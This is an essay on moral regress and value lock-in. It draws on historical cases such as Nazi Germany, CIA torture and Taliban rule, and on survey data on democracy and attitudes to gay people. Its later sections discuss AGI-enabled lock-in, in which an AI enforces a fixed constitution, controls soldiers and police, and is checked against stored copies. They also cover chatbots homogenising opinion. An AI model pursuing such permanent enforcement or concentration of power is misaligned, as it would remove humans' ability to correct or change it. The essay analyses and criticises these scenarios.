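The Nazis overpowered some Germans and persuaded others. In March 1933 they won only 44 per cent of the vote, even with many of their opponents under arrest, and by July they had banned every other party. They then tried to persuade the next generation. According to Buchanan and Powell, a manual told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". The teaching had lasting effects. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) found in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were considerably more antisemitic than those born before or after them.

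Germany's institutions recovered faster than its people's beliefs. The Allies abolished Nazi laws in 1945, and West Germany adopted a constitution based on human dignity in 1949. But in surveys by the American military government between late 1945 and the end of 1946, an average of 47 per cent of Germans in the American zone said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. If the Allies had let German voters choose their institutions in 1946, the recovery might have been much less secure.

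Some of this was new rather than a relapse. *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that the Holocaust was new and "not just a bigger pogrom". In Albersmeier's terms, taking away the rights of German Jews was regress, because they had lacked those rights before, while the death camps were a decline into something Germany had never done. The post also notes that fascist and communist governments used slave labour on an enormous scale in the century after most of the world had abolished slavery and serfdom. They had new justifications for it, so the old arguments against slavery may have seemed irrelevant.

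### Did the norm against torture die?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, the US Central Intelligence Agency tortured some of the people it captured. A Senate committee later counted at least 119 prisoners in the agency's detention programme and found that interrogators had used what the agency called "enhanced" techniques on at least 39 of them. They waterboarded one man 183 times, making him feel that he was drowning. In August 2002 government lawyers advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death.

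Ryder McKeown argued in *Norm Regress* (2009) that these events were the slow death of the norm against torture. Political scientists had tended to treat a norm as secure once states had internalised it, meaning they followed it without seriously considering the alternative. McKeown thought the American case showed that even such a norm could be undone, because officials had made torture a subject of respectable debate.

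Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann offer a way to resist this conclusion in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020). They distinguish disputes about whether a norm is valid from disputes about how it applies. A driver who denies that he was speeding still accepts the speed limit, unlike one who says that nobody should have to obey speed limits. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think that disputes over application can even strengthen a norm, while a widespread challenge to its validity is likely to weaken it. By this test, the norm against torture survived, because George W. Bush's administration insisted that the United States did not torture.

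This distinction is useful, but a government can make a norm ineffective by redefining its terms. If only pain comparable to that of organ failure counts as torture, interrogators can treat prisoners with great cruelty and still comply with the norm. McKeown was therefore right that something important had happened, though later events favour the view that the norm was robust. President Barack Obama restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's manual in 2009, and Congress made that restriction law in 2015.

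Public support for the ban on torture weakened while the United States was restoring it. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who thought torture of suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified rose from 43 per cent in 2004 to 53 per cent in 2011.

### Afghan girls, landmines and democracy

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and within weeks had shut girls out of secondary school. In December 2022 they closed the universities to women too. When UN Women surveyed more than 2,000 Afghans door to door in 2025, 92 per cent said it was important for girls to continue their schooling. People may not answer such questions frankly under the Taliban, but fear would presumably have made them less likely to say this. If the figure is even roughly right, Afghanistan has lost an institution and a practice that most of its people still believe in, because a group that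 never shared that belief won a war.

The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty are harder to judge. Countries that joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention promised never to use anti-personnel mines, which go on killing farmers and children long after a war ends. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave.

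The withdrawals fit the prediction that danger erodes moral gains, and here the danger is real. But they aren't obviously a case of exclusivist morality. Finnish politicians argued that Finland needed the mines to deter an invasion and would use them responsibly, not that Russian lives were worthless. Whether people see the withdrawals as regress will depend on whether they think the ban was right even for a country under threat or only ever reasonable in a safer Europe. On the second view, circumstances have changed but moral standards have not. The five countries have given up an institution, but their conduct will get worse only if they lay the mines.

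The broadest claim of current regress concerns democracy. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the level of democracy for the average person in the world has fallen back to its 1978 level. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of the report, 74 per cent of people live in autocracies and 7 per cent in liberal democracies. The V-Dem Institute also found that six of the ten countries where democracy had newly begun to decline were in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom.

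The average weights countries by population, so a decline in India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, can outweigh improvements in dozens of small countries. This weighting is reasonable if we care how many people live under bad governments, but it doesn't mean that the typical country is back to its 1978 level. The scores also depend heavily on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. But objective indicators can miss real damage, since a government can hold regular elections while it takes over the courts and the newspapers. Little and Meng's data also predate the most recent changes in the United States.

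### Attitudes to gay people

Opinion about homosexuality is a good test of Buchanan and Powell's theory because researchers have measured it for decades. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage in May 2026, down from 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Sixty-two per cent thought gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable, the lowest share since 2016. Most of the change was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 to 37 per cent. Some of the fall among Republicans could be due to a change in who calls themselves a Republican, but that wouldn't explain the fall in the national figure.

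*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) analysed tests that Americans had taken on a public website. The tests measured explicit bias by asking people how much they preferred straight people to gay people or the reverse, and implicit bias by timing how quickly they paired images and words for each group with good and bad words. The earlier *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes IV* had found that implicit anti-gay bias fell by 65 per cent between 2007 and 2020, and that recent trends had largely followed the researchers' forecasts. Implicit bias was forecast to fall by another 44 per cent between 2021 and 2024, but it rose by 9 per cent, and explicit bias rose by 10 per cent.

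Bartle (2026), in *Does the popularity of Heated Rivalry reveal acceptance or mask rising homophobia?*, objects that these are modest increases from historically low levels. The raw figures support him. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference, average explicit bias fell from 0.61 in 2007 to about 0.08 in 2021, then rose by roughly 0.01 by 2024. Charlesworth and colleagues report a 93 per cent rise in explicit bias among the youngest respondents, whose average moved from −0.17 to −0.01, or from a slight preference for gay people to almost no preference. It is odd to call that regress if the moral standard is equal regard.

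But a small average change can hide large changes in opposite directions. Explicit bias among conservatives rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals moved further towards preferring gay people. Bartle describes the recent American polls as a plateau, which is normal after rapid change, but he was writing before Gallup's 2026 survey, and an 18-point fall among Republicans is hard to reconcile with a plateau. There has probably been a serious reversal in one part of the population and little change in the rest. Most Americans are still far more accepting than their parents were, and the law on same-sex marriage has not changed. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the law changed but most people's beliefs apparently did not.

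Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity and political conflict caused the regress by making people fearful, and that politicians and social media turned this fear into hostility towards other groups. This explanation is very close to Buchanan and Powell's theory, and most of the implicit biases did begin to rise around the middle of 2020. But the researchers devised it after seeing the results, and some details don't fit. Covid-19 was most dangerous to the old, whose attitudes to gay people hardly changed. Liberals lived through the same pandemic and did not become more hostile. Political leadership explains the difference between the parties better than disease does. The sample is also made up of volunteers, though the researchers adjusted for changes in its age, politics and education.

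Britain in the 1980s is a more convincing example. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people who thought that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong rose from 50 per cent in 1983 to 64 per cent in 1987, when fear of AIDS was at its height and newspapers were presenting gay men as carriers of a plague. By 2022 the share had fallen to 9 per cent. Condemnation rose after the arrival of a frightening disease and hostile coverage, as Buchanan and Powell would predict, and the loss was temporary.

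### Fear or force?

The cases partly support Buchanan and Powell. Fear clearly helped the Nazis, the defenders of torture and the opponents of gay rights in the 1980s. It seems to have mattered much less in the restoration of French slavery.

Danger can also make people include some groups more while turning on others. In June 1941, with war approaching, President Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the American defence industry after Black leaders threatened to march on Washington. Eight months later he signed the order under which the army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Buchanan and Powell could say that an external enemy makes people unite and redefine who belongs to their group, but then we need to know in advance who will be included.

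Another difficulty is that the theory counts false beliefs about threats as well as true ones. Buchanan and Powell use such beliefs to explain the eugenics movement, whose leaders claimed that inherited defects caused poverty and crime, and that charity was helping people with these defects to outbreed everyone else and destroy civilisation. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure, while it was becoming one of the safest and most prosperous societies in history. The theory can accommodate this because eugenicists believed in a threat, but someone is always warning of a threat. If a loss confirms the theory whenever there was real danger or somebody was alarmed, it is hard to see what loss could count against it.

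Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard, and that their model should be judged by whether it helps to explain a wide range of cases. This is a fair defence of the model as a way to organise what historians already know, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which gains are at risk now. For that, researchers would have to measure how threatened people feel before anything is lost, and then check whether places where people feel most threatened regress more often.

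The free people of Guadeloupe, Black Louisianans, German Jews and Afghan schoolgirls lost their rights because they were overpowered, not because they came to agree that they shouldn't have them. Persuasion mattered more among the rest of the population, and often it only had to make people stop objecting. Fear may explain why a demagogue finds followers, but it explains less about why he wins, which also depends on who controls the soldiers and courts and who has the votes. Buchanan and Powell's recommendations to reduce disease and insecurity and to protect the public from manipulation are good, but following them wouldn't have protected Guadeloupe from Bonaparte's army.

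### How quickly do lost gains come back?

| Gain | Lost | Restored | Years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from slavery in Guadeloupe | 1802 | 1848 | 46 |
| Black voting rights in Louisiana | 1898 | 1965 | 67 |
| Equal legal rights for Jews in Germany | 1933 | 1945 | 12 |
| Legal protection from torture in CIA custody | 2002 | 2009 | 7 |
| Secondary schooling for Afghan girls | 2021 | Not yet | 5 so far |

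These dates are rough. Many Black Louisianans had managed to register before 1965, for example, and Congress had already tried in 2005 to stop abuse by interrogators. It is also hard to say whether recovery was faster than the first gain, because that depends on when we start counting. France abolished slavery in 1794, only five years after its revolution began but more than 150 years after it started using slaves in the Caribbean.

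The change was often fast once the people blocking it had lost power. France's new government abolished slavery again two months after the revolution of February 1848. In Mississippi, where the obstruction had been worst, about 7 per cent of eligible Black people were registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60 per cent were by 1967.

Black Mississippians had been kept from voting, but they had not forgotten how to vote or why they wanted to. Their quick return to voting was therefore different from the rapid relearning it resembles, which Fleishman and Parker found in people who had gone two years without practising a skill. By contrast, some Germans who had learned worse beliefs as schoolchildren in the 1930s still held them sixty years later.

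### What would a fair count look like?

We can't use these cases to estimate how often moral gains are lost, because they were chosen as famous losses. Books about moral progress have the opposite problem. They discuss abolition and votes for women because those reforms lasted, and rarely mention a reform that survived for only eighteen months. Suppose countries had made a hundred reforms and later reversed forty. An optimist could write an accurate book about ten that lasted, and a pessimist could write one about ten that were reversed, but readers couldn't work out the 40 per cent reversal rate from either book.

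A fair count would need to start with a list of gains chosen without regard to what happened to them later, such as every national law that extended the vote between 1850 and 1950. Researchers would then follow each gain until somebody reversed it or until the present day. They would have to allow for how little time recent gains have had to fail, and for reversals that share a cause, since one conqueror can undo the same reform in ten countries. Ideally they would follow beliefs and conduct as well as laws, though for most of history nobody recorded what ordinary people believed.

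They would also have to agree on what counts as a gain. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for legal abortion, says more than sixty countries have liberalised their abortion laws over the past thirty years and four have tightened them. Someone who thinks abortion is murder could accept these figures but count the liberalisations as losses and the tighter laws as recoveries.

Whether we find moral decline also depends on the starting date. In *Comparing and Integrating Biological and Cultural Moral Progress* (2017), Markus Christen, Darcia Narvaez and Eveline Gutzwiller accept that most societies have improved over the last few centuries by measures such as physical violence. But they argue that there is evidence of a global moral decline since people lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers, a period they take to cover about 99 per cent of human history. Buchanan and Powell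 have a much darker view of that period and cite evidence that organised warfare was common before there were states. Both sides have to use bones, tools and the few foraging societies that anthropologists have studied to infer how people treated each other, so the baseline is probably too uncertain to support a confident claim either way. Other philosophers date the decline much later. Sauer and colleagues mention Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that the Enlightenment left Western morality incoherent by abandoning Aristotle's idea that human life has a purpose.

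Nobody appears to have made a fair count of moral gains in general, but there are partial counts of particular kinds. Amnesty International found in the mid-2000s that more than fifty countries had abolished the death penalty since 1985, and that only four abolitionist countries had brought it back in that time: Nepal, the Philippines, Gambia and Papua New Guinea. All except Gambia have since abolished it again. This suggests that abolition is durable, at least over a few decades in which international pressure has mostly favoured it.

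Democracy is less secure, but it often recovers. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) examined every period since 1900 in which a country became substantially less democratic. In 52 per cent of these periods, and in 73 per cent of those in the last thirty years, the country soon began moving back towards democracy. About nine in ten of these recoveries brought the country back to at least its earlier level. The study only looks at countries where a decline had begun, so it can't show how likely a healthy democracy is to start declining.

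## How could values be locked in?

France could abolish slavery a second time in 1848 because Napoleon, who had restored it, was dead and had found no way to bind his successors. Value lock-in would rule out such a reversal. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argues that people alive today may be among the last who can change which values govern the future.

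### Molten glass

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can be blown into many shapes while hot but then sets. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes his phrase for this pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity". One of MacAskill's examples is the US Constitution. Delegates wrote it in under four months in 1787, and the states added ten amendments by 1791 but only seventeen more since. They ratified the latest in 1992, although James Madison had proposed it in 1789. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, a student called Gregory Watson campaigned for it after getting a C for a paper arguing that the states could still ratify it.

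The Constitution also shows that locked-in values can become open to change again. Three of the seventeen later amendments, which abolished slavery and extended citizenship and the vote, came after the Civil War. Conduct can also change while the text stays the same, as when Louisiana stopped Black men from voting even though the Fifteenth Amendment was never repealed.

Schliesser calls three of MacAskill's claims contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that rigidity tends to follow plasticity. The first is especially hard to check, because we can tell that a period was plastic only once we know what came after it.

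### Could slavery have lasted?

MacAskill's main evidence that values could have turned out differently is the abolition of slavery. If abolition was bound to happen, values might end up much the same whoever is in charge when they are locked in. If it was contingent, meaning it could easily not have happened, the values locked in might be terrible.

He first argues against the view that Britain abolished slavery because it no longer paid. In 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, which was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income. In the first four years after emancipation, British consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar than in the last four years of slavery. He then draws on the historian Christopher Brown, who argues that the American Revolution split the slaveholders. If Britain had kept its American colonies, planters from Virginia to Jamaica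 could have formed a single lobby and presented any attack on slavery as an attack on the rights of all colonists.

HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Brown, reports that he believes abolitionism might never have taken off if history had gone slightly differently. But Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that his book *Moral Capital* is about why the British movement began in the late 1780s and not earlier. Explaining the timing leaves open whether another movement would have succeeded fifty years later. Brown also once called abolition an accident, but he took the word back when he talked to MacAskill because abolition had many causes.

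MacAskill imagines rerunning history a hundred times. He thinks that in between ten and ninety of the reruns, a world with today's technology would probably still have at least 1 per cent of its people in slavery. This claim is less dramatic than it sounds, because an estimate he cites puts about 0.5 per cent of the world's actual population in forced labour or forced marriage, though not everyone would call all of that slavery.

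His worry about lock-in doesn't depend on these odds, however, because lock-in preserves a mistake if it comes before the correction. If rulers in 1750 had had a reliable way to make their values permanent, they could have kept slavery for ever, even if abolition would otherwise have been certain by 1900.

### Total and partial lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord discusses a related danger he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but can't escape a terrible state. In one kind, nobody wants the outcome, but competition forces everyone into it. In another, a small group imposes it on the rest. In the third, most people want it, perhaps because they have never recognised some great injustice. MacAskill gave an example of how this could happen on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If the Nazis had won the war, he said, people today might be congratulating themselves on their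 moral progress.

Ord's category and value lock-in only partly overlap. His category includes a dystopia that everyone hates but nobody can leave, even though nobody's values control it. Values could also, in principle, be locked in without terrible results.

The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines the extreme case, in which nobody can still change the values that determine the long-term future. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a looser definition, in which values become locked in when many different values might have prevailed beforehand but only a much smaller set could afterwards. If five ideologies are competing for control of the world and a war leaves only two with any chance, that is partial lock-in.

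MacAskill accepts that there is no sharp line here. He also points out that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody could leave, whereas in some of the worst cases, rulers could change their values at any time but never do.

### Why earlier attempts failed

In 221 BC the state of Qin finished conquering its Chinese rivals. Its rulers followed thinkers later known as Legalists, who favoured strict laws and a powerful state. The rulers burned the books of other schools and executed scholars. The dynasty fell fifteen years after the conquest, and the Han dynasty that replaced it eventually adopted Confucianism, one of the philosophies the Qin had tried to suppress.

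Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. But she died childless in 1558, after five years on the throne, and the next year, under her half-sister Elizabeth, Parliament outlawed the Mass.

Mary's project failed because rulers die and their successors may want something else. Regimes are also often overthrown, as the Qin was by rebels. Even when an ideology survives, its content tends to change. The early Han court mixed Daoist beliefs with Legalist policies and justified them with Confucian rituals, so a strict follower of any of the three might have been unhappy with the result. Sacred texts can vary too. The Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Greek Bible, contains two books that aren't in today's New Testament.

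Some attempts to lock in values still had very lasting effects, though destroying other people's values has been easier than preserving one's own. The crusade that Pope Innocent III began against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

### How AI could remove the causes of decay

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could remove the causes of this decay. MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a government that dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution for ever. The government would have to do five things.

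1. Preserve the constitution exactly. Computers can store several copies of a file, compare them and repair any that differ. If there are three copies, and each character has a one-in-a-million chance of damage between checks, the chance that the same character goes wrong in at least two of them is about three in a trillion. This assumes that the failures are independent and that the hardware stays in working order.
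2. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal. Unlike Mary, the AGI need not die. This assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend, which they can't yet do.
3. Stop the goal from drifting. The government would keep the original AGI in storage and reload it to check whether later versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. This assumes that the original could detect a change in successors that might be much cleverer than it is.
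4. Give the AGI the means of enforcement. If all soldiers and police were AIs and robots loyal to the constitution, they would have no reason to join a rebellion, and they could stop anyone from building disloyal ones. This assumes that people hand over this much power, or can't prevent it, and that no rival has a comparable force.
5. Survive disasters. Copies in many places would outlast a fire or an earthquake, and better forecasting would help the AGI to prevent floods and epidemics. This assumes that nothing unforeseen is powerful enough to destroy all the copies or overwhelm the institution.

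Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They don't predict that this will happen.

The argument needs all five assumptions. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the others were, the plan would have about a one in three chance of working. But a government that failed might be able to try again, and other governments might also try.

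### Living rulers and designed citizens

MacAskill adds ways values could persist without an AGI enforcing a constitution, such as immortality. He imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also just stop ageing, which would give them a selfish reason to hold on to power as well as an ideological one.

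People might also choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill expects most future minds to be designed AIs, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could choose the preferences of all new citizens wouldn't need to spy on them. The same technology could also stop moral change in a free society. Public opinion changes as younger generations replace older ones only because the young don't simply inherit their elders' views. If loving parents in 1950 could have made their children share their views on homosexuality, many probably would have.

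Adults might edit themselves. A religious zealot could choose to become certain of the faith whatever the evidence, and members of a political party might do the same to prove their loyalty. This assumes that beliefs and desires are separate enough for someone to fix one in place without disturbing the rest. That may be harder than it sounds, because a person's horror of torture, for example, seems to be connected to a great deal else in her mind.

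Finally, values could be locked in without a single ruler winning if everyone could defend what they had. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so hard to conquer that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. He admits that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were always temporary. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, lists the allocation of resources in space, a permanent world government and the legal rights of digital beings among the things people could lock in after developing AGI.

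MacAskill thinks a short period of secure power could lead to permanent power. Rulers who are safe for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the process could go on for ever depends on how the risk changes. If the rulers had a 10 per cent risk of losing power in each period, they would almost certainly lose it eventually. They would still have a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, a total of more than 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each period, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. MacAskill's argument therefore requires rulers to keep getting better at avoiding threats, without limit.

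In 2022, MacAskill put the chance of some kind of value lock-in at over 80 per cent, provided civilisation doesn't end first, and the chance that it would happen this century at over 10 per cent. He warned that these figures were extremely uncertain. They also include partial lock-in, so they are not estimates of the chance that a single set of values will dominate for ever.

### Can anyone copy a value?

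Values may be too vague to copy exactly. A computer can copy the sentence "Everyone deserves equal respect" perfectly, but people who accept it disagree about whether it rules out private schools.

Storing the original AGI along with the text would let the government ask it what the text was supposed to mean. However, the AGI would have to form new opinions about cases that nobody had considered. If James Madison could be asked today whether police may search a phone, his answer might depend on who explained phones to him. Officials could reduce this problem by always questioning a fresh copy of the AGI under the same conditions. Its answers would then be consistent, but they might still surprise the people who wrote the constitution. So the government might lock in one way of developing its values without being able to foresee where it would lead.

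Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it also changes, and in practice it "consistently rots". This is a good objection to anyone who relies on long life alone, since a Stalin who lived for a thousand years might well change his mind about many things. It is less damaging to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, because the kind of system they describe could bring back its founder every year and dismiss everyone who disagreed with him, which no firm has been able to do. However, nobody has tested such a system for even a decade, let alone a million years.

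### Will the powerful agree?

A single ruler could lock in values most easily, but Hanson doubts that there will be one. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce such a ruler. In that scenario, called "foom", one AI rapidly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, which Hanson considers unlikely. MacAskill replies in effect that power could concentrate more gradually, since a country with a small lead in AI might turn it into a decisive one.

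If power remained divided, the parties would have to agree on what to lock in. A coalition of the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, for example, would have trouble writing a shared moral code. MacAskill suggests that rivals could instead sign a treaty and give all their military AIs the goal of upholding it. Each side would need to be able to inspect and understand the other's AIs. The parties might agree only on something narrow, such as borders or a ban on certain weapons, and leave each society free to change its mind about everything else. That could prevent wars without fixing many values. But if each government then used AGI to fix its own country's values, there would be several local lock-ins instead of a global one.

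### What could still disturb them?

Past regimes fell to plagues, inventions and foreign armies. MacAskill expects such shocks to become rarer, because a world government would have no foreign enemies and people might eventually have invented everything. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. The comparison assumes that history will settle, which is the point in dispute. We also don't know how close we are to having invented everything, and a government that suppressed research to protect itself would be less prepared for a surprise.

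Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. If he is right, lock-in wouldn't be permanent. But a billion years is about four million times as long as the United States has had its constitution, and a cruel regime's eventual end would make little difference to the people living under it.

### Might they want to go on thinking?

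The people in power might not want to lock in their values. A dictator could become curious about ethics, or hand over power in old age. MacAskill accepts that this is possible, but thinks it less likely than we might hope. He argues that people who seize absolute power tend to be unusually callous and self-absorbed, and that a dictator never has to hear a good argument against his own views.

People with better values may also be tempted to lock them in. A democratic government that could protect human rights permanently might think it reckless not to, since fascists could win a later election. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill observes that a fascist government would have the same reason to protect itself against democracy. The temptation seems strongest for people who are sure they are right, who are also the least likely to have listened to their critics.

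Rulers might try to lock in a method instead, for example by requiring their successors to debate ethics freely and act on what they learn. MacAskill says the values that could persist include ones that come with a method for revising them. This would not be total lock-in, because the conclusions could still change. But if the method was flawed, for example because it gave no weight to animals, the people following it might never discover the mistake.

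### Echoes

Values could also converge without anyone planning it. Hanson distinguishes a takeover by one power from a long competition that gradually makes some values more common and may favour groups with many children. A third possibility is that people who all consult the same AI systems come to think alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility in language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on what people write, people read the models' answers, and developers train new models on what those people write next.

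In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes their own imperfect measurements and tells an AI what they think. The AI combines their views and reports back. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice.

Suppose *N* − 1 people share their views with an AI, which gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂. After one trip to the AI and back, one unit of evidence counts as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units across the group. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, this factor is 0.81, so old evidence fades to about an eighth of its initial weight after ten trips. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and old evidence grows to nearly seven times its initial weight after ten trips. Early errors then grow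 faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

So even modest trust can lead a large group to the wrong answer, but only if people never realise that they are hearing their own views repeated back to them. The model also assumes there is a true number to measure, so it fits a false belief about vaccine safety better than a disagreement about whether loyalty matters more than fairness.

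Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people, and the same model played an expert who knew what all of them thought. They discussed topics from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, opinions became much less varied and ended up near one extreme. One group started out divided, with an average in the middle of the scale, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to one end. Averaging alone would have left them in the middle, so the model's own leanings may have pushed them. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new outside evidence, whereas real people also argue with their families and read the news.

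The evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues picked out the ideas related to morality, politics or religion and measured their variety by checking how closely related two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined three dates when the chat site switched to a new version of a model, and the trend in variety turned downwards each time. Other measures of variety gave less consistent results.

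When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

This measure also can't establish value lock-in because it records which subjects people raised, not what they concluded. If thousands of users asked about abortion in the week of an election, the measure would show less variety even if half of them supported it and half opposed it. To show that chatbots make people's values converge, researchers would have to ask users for their moral opinions before and after months of use, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had used a different chatbot or none.

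Even if chatbots do have this effect, it would fall far short of total lock-in. People could switch to another system, developers could change how they train their models, and a generation that had grown up with one set of opinions could still find different ones in books. The danger is greater if a deliberate attempt at lock-in follows this narrowing, because a government that wanted to fix its people's values would then face fewer people with a reason to object.

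## If moral gains last, does lock-in become safer?

If a society's values drifted at random, luck would decide which ones were locked in, so the society would have good reason to fear lock-in. Lock-in seems safer if moral gains tend to last. Societies sometimes correct a moral error, and if they seldom return to it, their correct views should accumulate, so a later lock-in would preserve more good values. Someone who reasoned like this might worry less about lock-in, or even welcome it, since a truly permanent ban on slavery would have stopped Napoleon from restoring slavery.

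This is partly right. If a society corrects its errors quickly, keeps the corrections and has plenty of time before lock-in, its values will probably be good by then. But durable moral gains only mean that it keeps its corrections. It might still correct its errors too slowly, or run out of time.

### Errors that nobody has corrected yet

Suppose Britain's values had become permanent in 1840. Slavery would have stayed illegal in the West Indies, but a wife's earnings would still belong to her husband, and courts could still sentence men to death for having sex with each other. Making abolition permanent would not have helped wives or gay men.

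The errors that remain may also be harder to correct than earlier ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that past victims of discrimination and cruelty often won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither can digital minds designed never to complain or people who will never exist unless somebody creates them. If most of the victims who could speak up have already done so, our success in correcting the wrongs done to them is little evidence that we will correct the rest.

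Entrenchment can also protect an error as firmly as a gain. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress approved in 1861 in the hope of stopping Southern states from seceding. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented later amendments from granting that power. The war came anyway, and too few states ratified the amendment. If enough had, it would have become the Thirteenth Amendment, instead of the one that abolished slavery in 1865.

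A value's long survival does not show that it is a gain. Legal slavery lasted for thousands of years, and its worldwide abolition is recent. For most of recorded history, anyone who took durability as a sign of moral truth would have had to endorse slavery.

### Which of our values are gains?

Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably guilty of a moral catastrophe without knowing it. A moral catastrophe, in his sense, is serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that most of its members thought acceptable, so it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to get everything right. Many of those societies were also proud of their progress. The Romans, for example, were proud of having given up human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and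 kept slaves.

This argument judges the Romans by today's values, which could themselves be mistaken. If they are, whole societies can still be badly wrong without noticing, because ours is one of them.

Williams also argues from the number of ways we could go wrong. Suppose we consider fifteen possible catastrophes, such as legal abortion, our prisons and our neglect of the world's poor, and are 95 per cent confident in each case that it is not one. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power 15, or about 46 per cent.

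This figure depends heavily on how the possible errors are related. If the fifteen beliefs were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 95 per cent. If the errors excluded one another, as punishing criminals too harshly excludes punishing them too leniently, it would be only 25 per cent. Williams thinks his figure is generous, because a full list would be much longer and many of the errors do exclude one another. Whatever the exact number, a society could be right about nearly everything and still be doing something terrible. If a society locked in values that were right about everything except farm animals, it would go on slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give for 2025.

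There is also often no safe option to lock in. For example, a country kills people without justification if it fights too many foreign wars, but may abandon people to tyrants if it fights too few.

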